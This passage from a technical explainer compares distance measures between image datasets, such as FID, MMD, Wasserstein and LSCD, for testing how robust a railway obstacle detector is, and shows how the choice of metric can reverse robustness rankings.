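where d is the distance between two images and wᵢⱼ is the share of weight that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. Each image has to give up or receive exactly its own share. The tester computes all the distances between images of the first dataset and images of the second, and an algorithm finds the cheapest plan. For a single property such as brightness and two datasets of equal size, it is enough to sort both and average the differences between values of the same rank.

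The Wasserstein distance keeps growing even when the datasets no longer overlap. Suppose all training images have a brightness of 10, one test set has a brightness of 20 and another has a brightness of 200. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for both test sets, while the Wasserstein distances are 10 and 190. This helps considerably with robustness curves, where the tester wants to place thick fog at a greater distance than light fog.

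Optimal transport needs many images and a sensible way to measure the distance between any two of them, which raw pixels don't provide. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, it could not separate artificial images from real ones with fewer than 1,000 images in each set, although other measures could. The time for an exact calculation also grows with the cube of the number of images, so ten times as many images take about a thousand times as long. Becker and colleagues suggest approximations such as the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the embeddings onto many lines and averages the distances along them, which are easy to compute. Testers who have labels can use versions of optimal transport that take them into account.

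### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, avoids the search for a plan by summarising each dataset with a mean and a covariance. Its formula is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean embeddings of the two datasets. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The tester embeds all images with a network called Inception-v3, calculates the means and covariances, and puts them into the formula. If the embeddings follow normal distributions, the result is the square of a Wasserstein distance that uses squared distances between images.

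Researchers developed FID to judge generated images, but it can also compare training and test data. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (Milbich, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) uses it this way on benchmarks for finding similar images, with the ResNet-50 network as the encoder.

| Dataset | FID with the same classes in training and test | FID with the benchmark's usual split, different classes in each |
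|---|---|---|
| Birds | 4.87 | 52.62 |
| Cars | 2.33 | 8.59 |

A test set containing only car types absent from training was just slightly further from the training set than a random sample was. Milbich and colleagues conclude that new classes do not necessarily create a large shift. To create larger shifts, they swapped classes between the training and test sets to drive the two means apart, then removed the classes that were still close to the other set. The most extreme splits had an FID above 200. Whether accuracy falls as FID rises has to be tested separately.

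An FID of 8.59 is easier to interpret once the tester knows that chance alone produces 2.33. Milbich and colleagues caution that absolute values may not be comparable between datasets, and Becker and colleagues use FID only for relative comparisons. The value also depends on the encoder. Different implementations or layers of Inception-v3 can give incompatible results, so a tester should report which implementation and layer they used. Medical researchers sometimes replace Inception-v3 with an encoder trained on X-rays. A railway tester might use an encoder trained on track images, but could then no longer compare the results with published values.

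The card calls for enough images to make the estimates stable, but gives no number. Inception-v3 produces 2,048 numbers for each image, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and determining it fully takes at least 2,049 images. Sampling error also raises FID. If each of the 2,048 numbers had a variance of 1, two random samples of 2,000 images from the same source would differ by about 2 on the first term of the formula alone. With 20,000 images in each sample, the difference would be about 0.2. A small fog dataset may therefore measure as further away than a large rain dataset partly because it has fewer images.

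FID also compares only the means and covariances of two distributions. Suppose one dataset contains equal numbers of dark nights and bright middays, and another contains mostly twilight, with a smooth range of brightness on either side. If the two have the same mean and spread, a Fréchet distance based on brightness is zero. According to Becker and colleagues, the assumption of normality is reasonable for natural images but may fail for out-of-distribution content, which is what robustness tests examine.

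### Maximum mean discrepancy and Kernel Inception Distance

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that says how similar two images are. The squared discrepancy is

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent images from P, y and y′ are independent images from Q, and E stands for the average. The tester averages the similarity of pairs within the first dataset, then within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity of mixed pairs. If both datasets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs are as similar as the others, and the result is close to zero.

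A common kernel is the Gaussian one, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), where h is a width the tester must choose. If h is very small, every image resembles only itself, and if h is very large, all images look alike. Either way, the discrepancy nearly vanishes, even when the datasets clearly differ. Becker and colleagues warn that a poor choice can hide real differences or suggest differences that don't exist.

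The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, is the squared MMD between Inception-v3 embeddings with a fixed kernel, (x·y/d + 1)³, where x·y is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and d is how many numbers each embedding has. It doesn't pair any image with itself, so its average for two samples from the same distribution is zero whatever their size. This makes KID better suited than FID to small datasets, though individual results can be slightly negative. Because the kernel is fixed, the tester doesn't have to choose a width, but KID compares only the averages of the embedding's numbers, of their squares and cubes, and of products of two or three of them, so it can miss differences that a Gaussian kernel would detect.

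Xu and colleagues recommend MMD with embeddings because it separated real from artificial images with small samples and little computing time. According to the card, it takes a lot of computing time on large datasets. Both are right, because the number of pairs to compare within a set grows from about 2 million for 2,000 images to about 5 billion for 100,000. Testers with large datasets can use random subsets.

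An MMD can be hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues used it to compare men and women in a public collection of electrocardiograms and obtained 0.17. In a subset with four men for every woman, the MMD rose to 0.22. In another subset, with about as many men as women but hardly any healthy patients, it rose to 0.33. The mix of diagnoses affected the distance between the sexes more than the mix of sexes did, but the researchers could not have learned this from the MMD alone.

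### A classifier that tells the datasets apart

The tester can also train a classifier to guess which dataset an image comes from. This needs no obstacle labels, because the tester knows where each image came from. The tester trains the classifier on some of the images and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two datasets are the same size, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference, and 100% means it can always tell the datasets apart.

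The best possible classifier for telling two equally large datasets apart has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them, so the tester can estimate the distance as 2 × accuracy − 1. A real classifier is usually less accurate, which makes the estimate too low. An accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier was too simple or had too few images to learn from.

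Xu and colleagues used a version that needs no training. For each image, they found the nearest other image in the two datasets combined and guessed that both came from the same dataset. The guess was right 49.9% of the time for two sets of real photographs, and between 81% and 92% of the time for real photographs against artificial ones from four generators.

The accuracy in this version can also fall well below 50%. If one dataset were an exact copy of the other, every image's nearest neighbour would be its duplicate in the other dataset, and the accuracy would be 0%. If the developer split a video at random, one frame may be in the training data and the next, almost identical, in the test data, so testing the model would partly measure its memory. A railway tester could detect this overlap from an accuracy far below 50%.

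A classifier uses whatever difference is easiest to find. If the new camera prints the time in a corner of the image, the classifier will reach 100% accuracy from the digits alone, and the tester learns nothing about the weather. The tester can often find the cause by looking at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to one dataset, then remove the irrelevant difference and train again. Saturation has no such remedy. If the classifier can always tell clear air from light fog, its accuracy is also 100% for thick fog, so light and thick fog would sit at the same point on a robustness curve.

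### Hausdorff distance

All the distances so far depend on how common each kind of image is. The Hausdorff distance ignores frequency and measures the largest gap. For datasets A and B, the directed distance from A to B is

h(A, B) = maxₐ min_b d(a, b),

with a running over the images in A and b over those in B. The tester finds the nearest image in B for every image in A and keeps the worst case. The full Hausdorff distance is the larger of h(A, B) and h(B, A). For coverage, the directed distance from the intended use to the test set is the more useful, because it is large when some image from use has no counterpart in the test.

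Leaving out a rare condition, such as night fog, affects the directed Hausdorff distance much more than the Fréchet distance. Suppose the tester describes each image with a single number, which has a mean of 0 for ordinary images and 10 for night fog, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If 2% of the images show night fog, leaving them out gives a squared Fréchet distance of 0.56. Shifting every ordinary image by one standard deviation would give 1, so a test set with no night fog scores better than one that is slightly too bright throughout. With 1,000 images in each set, the directed Hausdorff distance from the full set to the one without night fog would be between 8 and 9, which the tester would almost certainly notice.

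Because this measure takes the maximum nearest-neighbour distance, a single faulty image can determine the result. Becker and colleagues had a similar problem with the range, which also depends only on extreme values. The patients in their heart recordings had an age range of 298 years because the dataset lists everyone over 99 as 300 to protect their privacy. On the railway, one photograph taken with the lens cap on would be enough. Testers can replace the maximum with a high percentile of the nearest-neighbour distances, but they have to choose it carefully, because the 99th percentile would ignore only the lens cap, while the 95th would also ignore all the night fog.

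### The same two datasets under six measures

The measures can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose a tester records the brightness of each image, on a scale where the training images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tester has two new datasets, set B and set C (unrelated to the test sets in the railway table). Set B has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so its images are brighter throughout. Set C has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so its average brightness matches the training images, but it has darker nights and stronger glare.

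For normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the squared Fréchet distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². It is 1 for both sets, in one case because of the mean and in the other because of the spread. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D(1‖2) = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½.

The divergence of set C from the training data is therefore ln(½) + 4/2 − ½, or 0.81, and the divergence of the training data from set C is ln 2 + 1/8 − ½, or 0.32.

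| Measure | Training and set B | Training and set C |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of the test set from training | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence of training from the test set | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Squared MMD, cubic kernel as in KID | 22 | 27 |
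| Accuracy of the best possible dataset classifier | 69% | 66% |
| Hausdorff distance, typical value for 1,000 images each | about 1.3 | about 3.7 |

The divergence ranks the sets differently depending on its direction because each direction averages over different images. Set C contains very dark and very bright images that rarely occur in training, and these add a lot to the divergence when the average is over set C. When the average is over the training images, it includes only images of kinds that are fairly common in set C.

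With MMD, the order of the sets changes with the kernel, because the cubic kernel gives much more weight to extreme values. KID, which uses the cubic kernel, has no upper limit, although its card gives a range of 0 to 1. Even with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD for set B is 0.03 at a width of 0.1, 0.18 at a width of 1 and 0.01 at a width of 10, so an MMD value can't be interpreted without knowing the kernel and its width.

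All the rows are correct, but which one is useful depends on how the detector fails, and the tester cannot learn that from the images alone. If the detector failed on every image more than two standard deviations from the training mean, it would fail on 16% of set B and 32% of set C. If it failed instead on every image more than one standard deviation brighter than the mean, it would fail on 50% of set B and 31% of set C.

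### Counting combinations in a learned space

A tester can't tell from a single distance which images are missing. The combination counts in the previous section show this, but they require a list of factors and a label for every image. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses a network to find the factors, then counts combinations in the usual way.

The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the numbers towards independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ideally, each number then corresponds to one way the images vary, such as the size or position of an object. Some of the numbers usually carry no information, and the method drops them.

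Dola and colleagues divide the range of each remaining number into intervals of equal probability and use these as categories, like "day", "dusk" and "night". Before counting, they remove test images that a separate detector classifies as out-of-distribution. They also discard images whose numbers are jointly improbable under the normal distribution, and leave out combinations that only such images could contain.

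One example uses simple drawings of white shapes on a black background. The encoder produced ten numbers, of which five were useful. Dividing the range of each useful number into four intervals gave 20 intervals to cover. The method rejected one of the four test images, which was completely black. The other three could have covered at most 15 intervals, and they covered 11 of the 20, or 55%. The decoder could turn the nine missing intervals into pictures, although they had no names like "large heart, top left", and two generated images were enough to cover them all.

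The coverage percentage depends heavily on the settings. In their main experiments, Dola and colleagues counted three-way combinations and used 20 intervals for each number. With eight numbers, this gives up to 448,000 combinations. They chose 20 intervals because no test set then exceeded 80% coverage, which left room to compare methods of generating further tests. That is sensible for an experiment, but a coverage figure such as 70% is only useful for comparing test sets under the same settings.

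Dola and colleagues report that test sets with higher coverage tended to contain more images that caused errors. They also found their measure more sensitive to new kinds of test image than measures based on the activity inside the tested network. Most of their experiments used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, showing digits, clothes, animals and vehicles. Track images are much larger, and the obstacles in them can be tiny. An autoencoder that reconstructs the sky, the rails and the embankment well can leave out a distant person with very little added error, so the person may not affect any of its numbers.

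The reference data are also a problem for the railway, because the method learns its factors from training images that include no night fog. If the tester adds photographs of night fog, the out-of-distribution detector may well reject them, so they add nothing to the coverage, which can reach 100% without them. The measure therefore shows how well a test covers the training conditions, which may be much narrower than the conditions of use. The tester could avoid this by training the autoencoder on images recorded on the line. That requires no labels, but the recordings have to run long enough to include rare weather.

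### What each measure requires

All of these measures work without obstacle labels or the detector. To judge coverage with any of them, the tester needs images from the intended use.

| Measure | Data | Encoder | Sample size | Knowledge of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Shares of images in bins, or an assumed distribution | Not needed for simple properties such as brightness | Enough images to fill every bin that matters | Which properties matter and how to divide them |
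| Wasserstein distance | Individual images and a sensible distance between them | Needed, except for simple properties | Over 1,000 images per set in the 2018 experiments; very large sets need approximations | Little to calculate it; some to explain a large value |
| FID | Mean and covariance of the embeddings | Inception-v3 or a stated substitute, the same for both sets | Several thousand images or more, in sets of similar size | Whether the encoder suits the scenes |
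| MMD and KID | Pairs of images and a kernel | Needed, except for simple properties; Inception-v3 for KID | Works with smaller sets than FID; large sets need random subsets | The scale of difference that matters, to set the kernel width |
| Dataset classifier | Images marked only with the dataset they come from | Optional | Enough to train the classifier and test it on separate images | Which differences are irrelevant, so that the tester can remove them |
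| Hausdorff distance | Individual images, free of faulty recordings | Needed, except for simple properties | Enough to include rare conditions; the result changes with sample size | Which extreme images are faults and which are real conditions |
| Input Distribution Coverage | Unlabelled images that represent the conditions to cover | A variational autoencoder trained on those images | Enough images to train the autoencoder | Whether the training images include all intended conditions |

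## Comparing datasets with labels or the model under test

If two datasets contain the same images with different correct labels, as with the crate that counts as an obstacle in only one of two countries, the distance between them is zero under every measure in the previous section. Measuring this difference requires labels for both datasets. A tester who wants to know which changes disturb a particular detector can also calculate distances inside its network, but this requires access that developers often don't give.

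### Adding labels to the distance

In the Wasserstein distance, each pair of matched images contributes the distance between the two images. In *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020) add a second term for the difference between their labels and call the result the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance.

Labels such as "obstacle" and "clear" are only names, with no obvious distance between them. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore replace each label with the collection of images that carry it. *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) explains that in a dataset of handwritten digits, the label "1" becomes the distribution of all images of a 1. The distance between two labels is then the Wasserstein distance between their collections of images.

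For an image x with label y in one dataset and an image x′ with label y′ in the other, the cost of a match is

c = (d(x, x′)ᵖ + W(y, y′)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where d is the distance between the images, W is the distance between the labels, and p is a number the tester chooses, at least 1. With p = 1, the cost is simply the sum of the two distances. The tester calculates W for every pair of classes, works out the cost of every possible match, and has an algorithm find the cheapest overall plan. The average cost under that plan is the distance between the datasets.

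Suppose two railways use the same four photographs, which show objects 10, 30, 50 and 70 centimetres tall, and the tester describes each image only by the object's height. The first railway counts an object as an obstacle if it is at least 40 centimetres tall, the second if it is at least 20. With p = 1, the distances between their classes are as follows.

| | Second railway, "clear" (10) | Second railway, "obstacle" (30, 50, 70) |
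|---|---|---|
| First railway, "clear" (10, 30) | 10 | 30 |
| First railway, "obstacle" (50, 70) | 50 | 10 |

The optimal plan matches each photograph to itself, so the image part of the cost is zero for every photograph. The 30-centimetre object changes from "clear" to "obstacle", which adds 30. The other three keep their labels but add 10 each, because the contents of their classes have changed. The average is 15, whereas a distance based on the images alone would be 0. The tester can also see from the plan which photograph contributes most to the distance.

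The method has its own weakness because it ignores the names of the labels. Suppose the second railway used the same 40-centimetre threshold but labelled every obstacle "clear" and every clear track "obstacle". Each class would still have an exact counterpart in the other dataset, so the distance would be zero, but a detector trained on the first dataset would be wrong about every image in the second. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi ignore the names on purpose so that they can compare datasets with unrelated labels, such as digits and animals. A tester whose datasets share label names can add a fixed penalty for matching images with different labels.

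Calculating the distances between classes can be very slow. If the largest class grows in proportion to the dataset, the worst-case time for this step grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of images, so ten times as many images can take more than 100,000 times as long. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi save time by treating the images in each class as normally distributed and comparing only their means and covariances, using the same formula as the Fréchet distance. The result is never larger than the exact distance, and the two are equal if the classes are normally distributed.

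Their experiments are about transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one dataset and then retrain part of it on another. They used four collections of handwritten characters and one of clothing, and repeated each transfer ten times. The smaller the distance between two collections, the more the first round of training tended to help. By this distance, the digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, were closer to a set of handwritten letters than to another set of digits. Training on those letters first did turn out to help most with MNIST.

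A tester usually has a finished detector that nobody will retrain on the new data, so these results are only indirect evidence that the distance would predict the detector's errors. For example, swapped names do little harm in transfer learning because retraining corrects them. The method also assumes that each image belongs to a class. A railway detector marks positions, so the tester would have to reduce its labels to something like "obstacle present" and "track clear", and would lose the obstacle's position.

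Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left the model out of their distance, so it has the same value for every detector. A foggy dataset is equally far from the training data for a detector that works well in fog and for one that doesn't.

### Distances inside the tested network

To include the model, the tester can run the images through the network under test and record the activations, the numbers one of its layers produces. They are an embedding like those in the previous section, but come from the detector instead of an independent encoder. The tester usually takes the activations from one of the last layers, because the network computes its output from them.

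The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations z lie from a class of training images, relative to the spread of that class. Its formula is

M(z, c) = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)),

where μ_c is the mean of the activations for training images of class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix. With a single number per image, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If a class has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a test image 5 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The tester takes the distance to the nearest class, so the test images don't need labels, and can then average over the dataset or count the images above some threshold.

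The Mahalanobis distance describes each class by its mean and covariance, which can be misleading if the class has an irregular shape. Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, uses individual training images instead. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) describe the distance-based version in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*. For a test image that the network assigns to some class, the tester measures the distance a to the nearest training image in that class, then the distance b from that training image to the nearest one in any other class. The surprise is a/b. If a is 2 and b is 8, the surprise is 0.25. A value near or above 1 means the test image is about as far from its assigned class as that class is from its neighbour, or farther.

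To turn this into a measure for a whole test set, the tester divides the range of surprise values into equal intervals, often 1,000, and calculates the share that contain at least one test image. This share is the surprise coverage. It depends on the size of the test set, since 100 images can fill at most 10% of 1,000 intervals. Calculating it also takes a lot of computing time, because the tester must search the training data for the nearest neighbours of every test image.

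Vekariya and colleagues point out a more basic weakness. Surprise adequacy starts from the class that the network chose, so an image that the network gets wrong can be just as close to the training images of its supposed class as one that it gets right. They propose another measure, latent space class dispersion or LSCD, which uses the correct label. For N classes,

LSCD = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ‖zᵢⱼ − cᵢ‖,

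where nᵢ is the number of test images in class i, zᵢⱼ are the activations for the j-th of them, and cᵢ is the mean of the activations for the training images of that class. In words, the tester measures how far each test image is from the centre of its true class, averages within each class, and then averages over the classes.

Vekariya and colleagues interpret an LSCD close to that of the training data as a sign that the test images are too similar to the training images, and a higher value as a sign of a better test set. That can be right, but LSCD is an average distance and doesn't measure coverage. A test set made up of a thousand copies of one misread image in each class would have a high LSCD but test very little.

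### How LSCD performed

Vekariya and colleagues tried the measure on three image collections: the MNIST digits, house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). For each, they compared the ordinary test images with difficult ones. To make the difficult images, they took images that the network had classified correctly, applied alterations such as fog, rain, blur and contrast changes, and kept the results that the network misclassified. They made three difficult sets for each collection, using slightly different methods, and got similar results. The table shows one of the three.

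| Test images | Accuracy | Surprise coverage | LSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.6% | 0.43 | 25.3 |
| MNIST, difficult | 3.9% | 0.61 | 57.2 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 92.8% | 0.62 | 6.1 |
| SVHN, difficult | 9.5% | 0.53 | 10.7 |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 99.7% | 0.58 | 55.7 |
| GTSRB, difficult | 1.6% | 0.77 | 186.7 |

LSCD was much higher for the difficult images in all three collections, while surprise coverage moved in the wrong direction for the house numbers. However, this comparison favours LSCD because the researchers selected images that the network misclassified, and such images tend to lie far from the centre of their true class.

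They therefore also compared the measures with the mutation score, which software engineers use to judge tests by the faults those tests reveal. They trained 129 faulty versions of the networks, called mutants, by introducing 15 kinds of mistake, such as wrong labels, noisy training images or an unsuitable learning rate. The mutation score is the share of test images on which a mutant and the original network disagree. The next table gives the correlation of each measure with this score across the mutants.

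| Measure | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| LSCD | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | −0.94 | −0.93 | −0.99 |

LSCD was also about 36 times as fast as the fastest version of surprise coverage, taking less than 3 minutes for all 129 mutants compared with 100 minutes. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that LSCD could replace mutation testing, which requires training many extra networks.

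But plain accuracy tracked the mutation score even more closely, and a tester who can calculate LSCD already has the labels needed for accuracy. Accuracy and the mutation score should be closely related here. If the original network is right about 99.7% of the ordinary traffic signs, a mutant that disagrees with it is nearly always wrong, so the mutation score on those images nearly equals the mutant's error rate. The correlations also compare damaged networks with each other, whereas a tester wants to know which of several test sets is best for one network. LSCD may still be useful for finding classes with images far from the class centre, including images that the network barely gets right.

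### What the tested network cannot show

Suppose fog hides a person on the track, and the last layer of the railway detector produces the same activations as for an empty track in clear weather. The Mahalanobis distance and the surprise are then both small, because these activations are typical of the training images. Two images with identical last-layer activations always get the same output. This is useful when the correct answer is also the same, because the tester can ignore a change that doesn't affect the detector, such as a new colour of train. When the correct answers differ, at least one output is wrong, even though the distance between the images is zero.

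The same thing could happen with the classifier that had learned to detect snow instead of telling huskies from wolves. A picture of a wolf in a town might produce activations typical of huskies, so they wouldn't suggest that the image was unusual. LSCD would show the problem, because it measures the distance to the true class. But the tester would need a labelled picture of a wolf in a town, and could then also see the problem from the classifier's wrong answer.

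An encoder independent of the detector has its own blind spots, which may well differ from the detector's. It is also more likely to react to changes that make no difference to the detector. A tester with access to both can look for images to which they give different distances. If the encoder puts a group of images far from the training data and the detector puts them close to it, either the detector is robust to the change or it misses something important. Labelling a sample of those images would show which.

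Distances from different networks are also on different scales. The house-number network has an LSCD of 10.7 on images it nearly always gets wrong, while the digit network has an LSCD of 25.3 on images it nearly always gets right. Vekariya and colleagues attribute such differences to the architecture, the number of classes and the size of the space that the activations occupy. They measured LSCD on the class scores. The network chooses the class with the highest score, so doubling all the scores would double the LSCD without changing any of the network's choices.

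The Mahalanobis distance and surprise adequacy don't change when all activations double. LSCD does, but a tester can remove this dependence on scale by dividing it by its value on the training data. For the digits, this gives 1.01 for the ordinary test images and 2.28 for the difficult ones. For the house numbers, it gives 1.01 and 1.76. Even after this division, a value of 2 doesn't mean the same thing for two networks that respond to different features of an image. Retraining a detector may also change the distance between two unchanged datasets, so the tester has to check any threshold again.

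### Diversity against coverage

Access to the network doesn't necessarily lead to better tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) compared white-box measures, which use the inside of the tested network, with black-box measures, which use only the images. The comparison covered six combinations of five networks and four collections of small images (digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects).

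Their most successful measure, geometric diversity, describes the variety within one test set and doesn't compare two datasets. The tester embeds the images with an independent encoder, here VGG-16, and writes the embeddings as the rows of a matrix V. The diversity is the determinant of VVᵀ, which is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. Two images with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while two similar ones with (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01. The measure is zero if the set contains duplicates or more images than an embedding has dimensions, so testers with large datasets may have to work with subsets.

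The researchers examined whether diverse test sets reveal more faults. To count faults, they grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults for each combination. To check the clusters, they retrained two of the networks on most of the images from one cluster at a time. The retrained networks correctly classified about two thirds of the remaining images in that cluster, but fewer than a third of those in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to reflect somewhat separate causes of error.

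They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether sets that scored higher on a measure revealed more faults. Six combinations and five sizes gave 30 comparisons for each measure. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30. The seven white-box measures had such a correlation in 18 of their 210 comparisons, and distance-based surprise coverage had none.

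The correlations for geometric diversity were consistent but modest, between 0.25 and 0.39 in four of the six combinations. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also report that neither diversity nor white-box coverage was significantly correlated with the share of images that the network got wrong. Diversity may help a tester find more kinds of error, but it shows no sign of predicting how often errors occur. Diversity also doesn't depend on the intended use, so adding holiday photographs to a railway test set would increase it.

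The choice of encoder may have favored geometric diversity, because the researchers used VGG-16 both to measure diversity and to group the errors. In two combinations, they clustered all images, whether classified correctly or not, and found no positive relation between the number of clusters a test set covered and the number of faults it contained. This makes it less likely that the result for geometric diversity is a side effect of the clustering, though repeating the experiment with a different encoder for the errors would be a stronger check. The networks were also not very accurate. One classified 88% of the MNIST digits correctly, while a network of the same basic design reached 98.6% in Vekariya and colleagues' experiments. The activations of a better-trained network might predict faults better.

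Vekariya and colleagues later found that surprise coverage had an average correlation of only 0.25 with their mutation score, which supports the earlier finding. LSCD did much better, but unlike the measures in the earlier comparison, it uses the correct labels of the test images.

### What the tester has to obtain

Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that testers often cannot access the network's internals or its training data, especially when another company supplies the model. The table shows what each measure requires for a comparison with the training data. The exception is geometric diversity, which requires only the test set.

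| Measure | Access to the network | Training data | Labels for the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Transport Dataset Distance | None | Images and labels | Needed |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | Labelled images, or the mean and covariance of each class | Not needed |
| Surprise adequacy | Activations and predicted classes | Activations for all training images | Not needed |
| LSCD | Activations | Labelled images, or the centre of each class | Needed |
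| Geometric diversity | None | None | Not needed |

The tester doesn't always need full access to the weights. The developer can provide a program that returns the activations for any image. For LSCD on the last layer, the raw class scores are enough, but a final answer such as "obstacle" or "clear" is not. The developer can also keep the training images private and share only the class means and covariances, which are sufficient for the Mahalanobis distance. The tester then has to trust that the developer calculated them from the actual training data and with the version of the network that will run on the train. Surprise adequacy is harder to calculate this way because it needs the activations for every training image.

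Labels for data from the intended use are often the hardest to obtain. Someone has to decide the correct answer under the rules of the railway where the train will run, and in night fog even a person may not see the obstacle in the image. The tester may need a second sensor, or a staged scene in which the position of every object is known.

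## How the choice of metric changes a robustness verdict

A tester with labelled test sets can plot a robustness curve for each of two models and recommend the one that tolerates the greater distance. Changing the distance metric can change the recommendation, even when every detection rate stays the same.

Suppose model A finds 90% of obstacles in daytime fog and 60% on clear nights, and model B finds 60% in fog and 90% at night. Both find 95% on the original test set, and the operator requires 80%. The tester must place fog and night on the horizontal axis. Mean brightness would probably put fog nearer to the training images, since a foggy day is still fairly bright. A measure of sharpness might put night nearer, because fog blurs the whole scene while objects in the headlights keep their edges. The distances in the table are invented. The tolerated distance is the distance at which the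 detection rate, interpolated linearly between the measured values, first drops to 80%.

| Metric | Distance of fog | Distance of night | A tolerates | B tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| Sharpness | 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 1.33 |

Measured by brightness, model A tolerates about three times as much change as model B, but measured by sharpness the reverse is true. On the brightness axis, B's curve drops to 60% in fog and climbs back to 90% at night. A curve that rises again is a warning that the metric does not order the conditions by difficulty for that model. Night is harder for A and fog is harder for B, so no single metric can order the conditions correctly for both models, and the tester should report fog and night separately.

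### Stretching and reordering the scale

Two metrics can differ only in how they stretch the scale, for example if one squares every distance given by the other. Switching between them does not change which model tolerates the greater distance, because each model still fails at the same test set. If both models fail between the same two test sets, the fraction of the gap at which each curve crosses the requirement depends only on the detection rates. On the brightness axis, A's curve crosses a third of the way from fog to night, whatever the distance between them.

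Changing the metric can reorder the test sets by distance and so change which model ranks as more robust, but only if each model does better than the other on some test set. If model A did at least as well as model B on every test set, it would tolerate at least as great a distance under any metric.

The rule about stretching applies only to the ranking by tolerated distance. If the operator requires a tolerance of at least 1.5, A fails on the brightness axis in the table. If night were at a distance of 5 instead of 2, A would tolerate 2.33 and pass. Stretching can also matter if the requirement loosens with distance, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory allows, unless the tester stretches the requirement line along with the scale.

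Stretching the distances can also change rankings by average performance along the curve. Suppose a third model, C, finds 95% of obstacles on the original test set, 82% in fog and 74% at night. With fog at distance 1 and night at distance 2, the average height of the curve is 83.8% for A and 83.3% for C. With night at distance 5, it is 78.5% for A and 80.1% for C, because the segment between fog and night now counts four times as much. A tolerates the greater distance in both cases.

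### Reversals in published comparisons

Even simple pixel distances can rank the same changes differently. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three that researchers use to study adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. L₀ is the number of changed pixels, L₂ is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

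Suppose a greyscale image has a million pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1. A thin haze changes every pixel by 0.01, and an insect on the lens turns 100 white pixels black. Both changes have an L₂ distance of 10. By L₀, the image with the insect is much closer to the original, with 100 changed pixels against a million. By L∞, the hazy image is closer, because its largest change to any pixel is 0.01 against 1. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and they leave open which is best.

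The choice of distance limit has reversed rankings of real models. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared four training methods meant to protect networks against adversarial examples. It measured the share of small everyday photographs for which an attack found an error within a given L∞ limit. At a limit of 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the network trained on attacked images did best, with errors on 38% of the photographs. At 4/255 it had errors on 68%, compared with 57% for another method. At 8/255 it was the worst of the four, with errors on 92%.

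Changing the distance also changed which network was more robust. At one commonly used L∞ limit, a network trained for L₂ robustness was more robust than one trained to resist several kinds of change, but at a commonly used L₂ limit it was less robust. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 recent papers on the subject reported results for only one limit. Plotting the error at every size of change, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed, removes the need to choose a limit but still requires choosing a distance.

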